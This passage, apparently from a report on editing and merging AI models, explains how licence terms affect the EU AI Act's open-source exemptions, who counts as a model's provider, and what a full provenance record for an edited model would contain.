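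The licence also affects legal duties. A model can qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions only if its licence lets people use, modify and redistribute it freely. The licence may require credit or the same terms for modified versions, and it may include proportionate safety restrictions. A ban on commercial use disqualifies the model, as does a special condition for companies with very many users. Llama 3.1 has such a condition for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so it appears not to qualify. An editor who merges several models has to follow the terms of all of them, so one model with a non-commercial licence could rule out commercial use of the merged model.

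The European Commission regards the person who uploads a model as its provider, not the company that runs the repository. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the models theirs was made from and label it a fine-tune or a merge, but they don't have to. Even a complete record of a model's ancestors doesn't show how strongly each vector was applied or what anyone tested.

A useful record would let another person rebuild the edited model and judge the risks. It would include a digital fingerprint of the exact version of each parent, and a list of every vector with its λ, the data used to make it and who labelled that data. It would also include the finished model's test results, the tests the editor skipped, and the number of candidates the editor tried before choosing this one. For the experiment with downloaded vectors, that number would be 427.
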